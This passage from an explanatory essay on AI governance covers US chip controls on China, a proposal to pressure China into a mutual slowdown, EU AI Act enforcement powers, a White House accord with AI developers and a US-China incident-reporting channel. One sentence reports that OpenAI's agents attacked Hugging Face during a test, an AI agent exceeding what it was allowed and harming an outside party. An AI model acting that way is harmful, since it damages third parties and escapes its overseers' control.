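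Even strict enforcement might not add much to the American lead. By the Institute for Progress's figures, China would keep about 56% of its computing power if the United States eliminated both remote access and smuggled chips. At 3.25 months per doubling of computing power, that loss would put China a little under three months further behind. The effect could be greater if China's frontier developers rely on these sources more than other Chinese companies do, or if the controls also prevented future growth.

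Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would use such pressure to obtain an agreement. He thinks China will never accept one that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle Chinese AI unless both countries slow down. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a state that values winning alone at 12 and mutual restraint at 10 will race, but a penalty of more than 2 for racing would make it prefer restraint. The penalty works only if China can avoid it by cooperating. Amodei's plan to seek cooperation while keeping the controls is weak on this point, because controls that stay in force whatever China does give it no reason to slow down.

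The European Union has broader legal powers over companies. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability or recall the model, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the law does not cover military uses, or research and testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a similar accident might happen before the Commission has any power to intervene.

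On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, the lowest-rated American developer in the institute's index. The accord calls for internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company, but no court can enforce it.

The United States and China began talks despite public hostility to pacing. After Amodei's September essay, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later that month, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. If an American or Chinese AI agent accidentally attacked the other country, officials could use the channel to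 explain that it was not an act of war. The arrangement does not limit what either country may build.

No government has publicly ordered a frontier developer to close or threatened military action against a foreign AI project. No careful developer has publicly asked for such a threat. There are also no known cases of covert sabotage, but this is weaker evidence that none has happened, since the states involved would try to keep it secret. Researchers discovered Stuxnet only after it had damaged Iran's centrifuges, and an AI company whose training runs kept failing might blame its own engineers.
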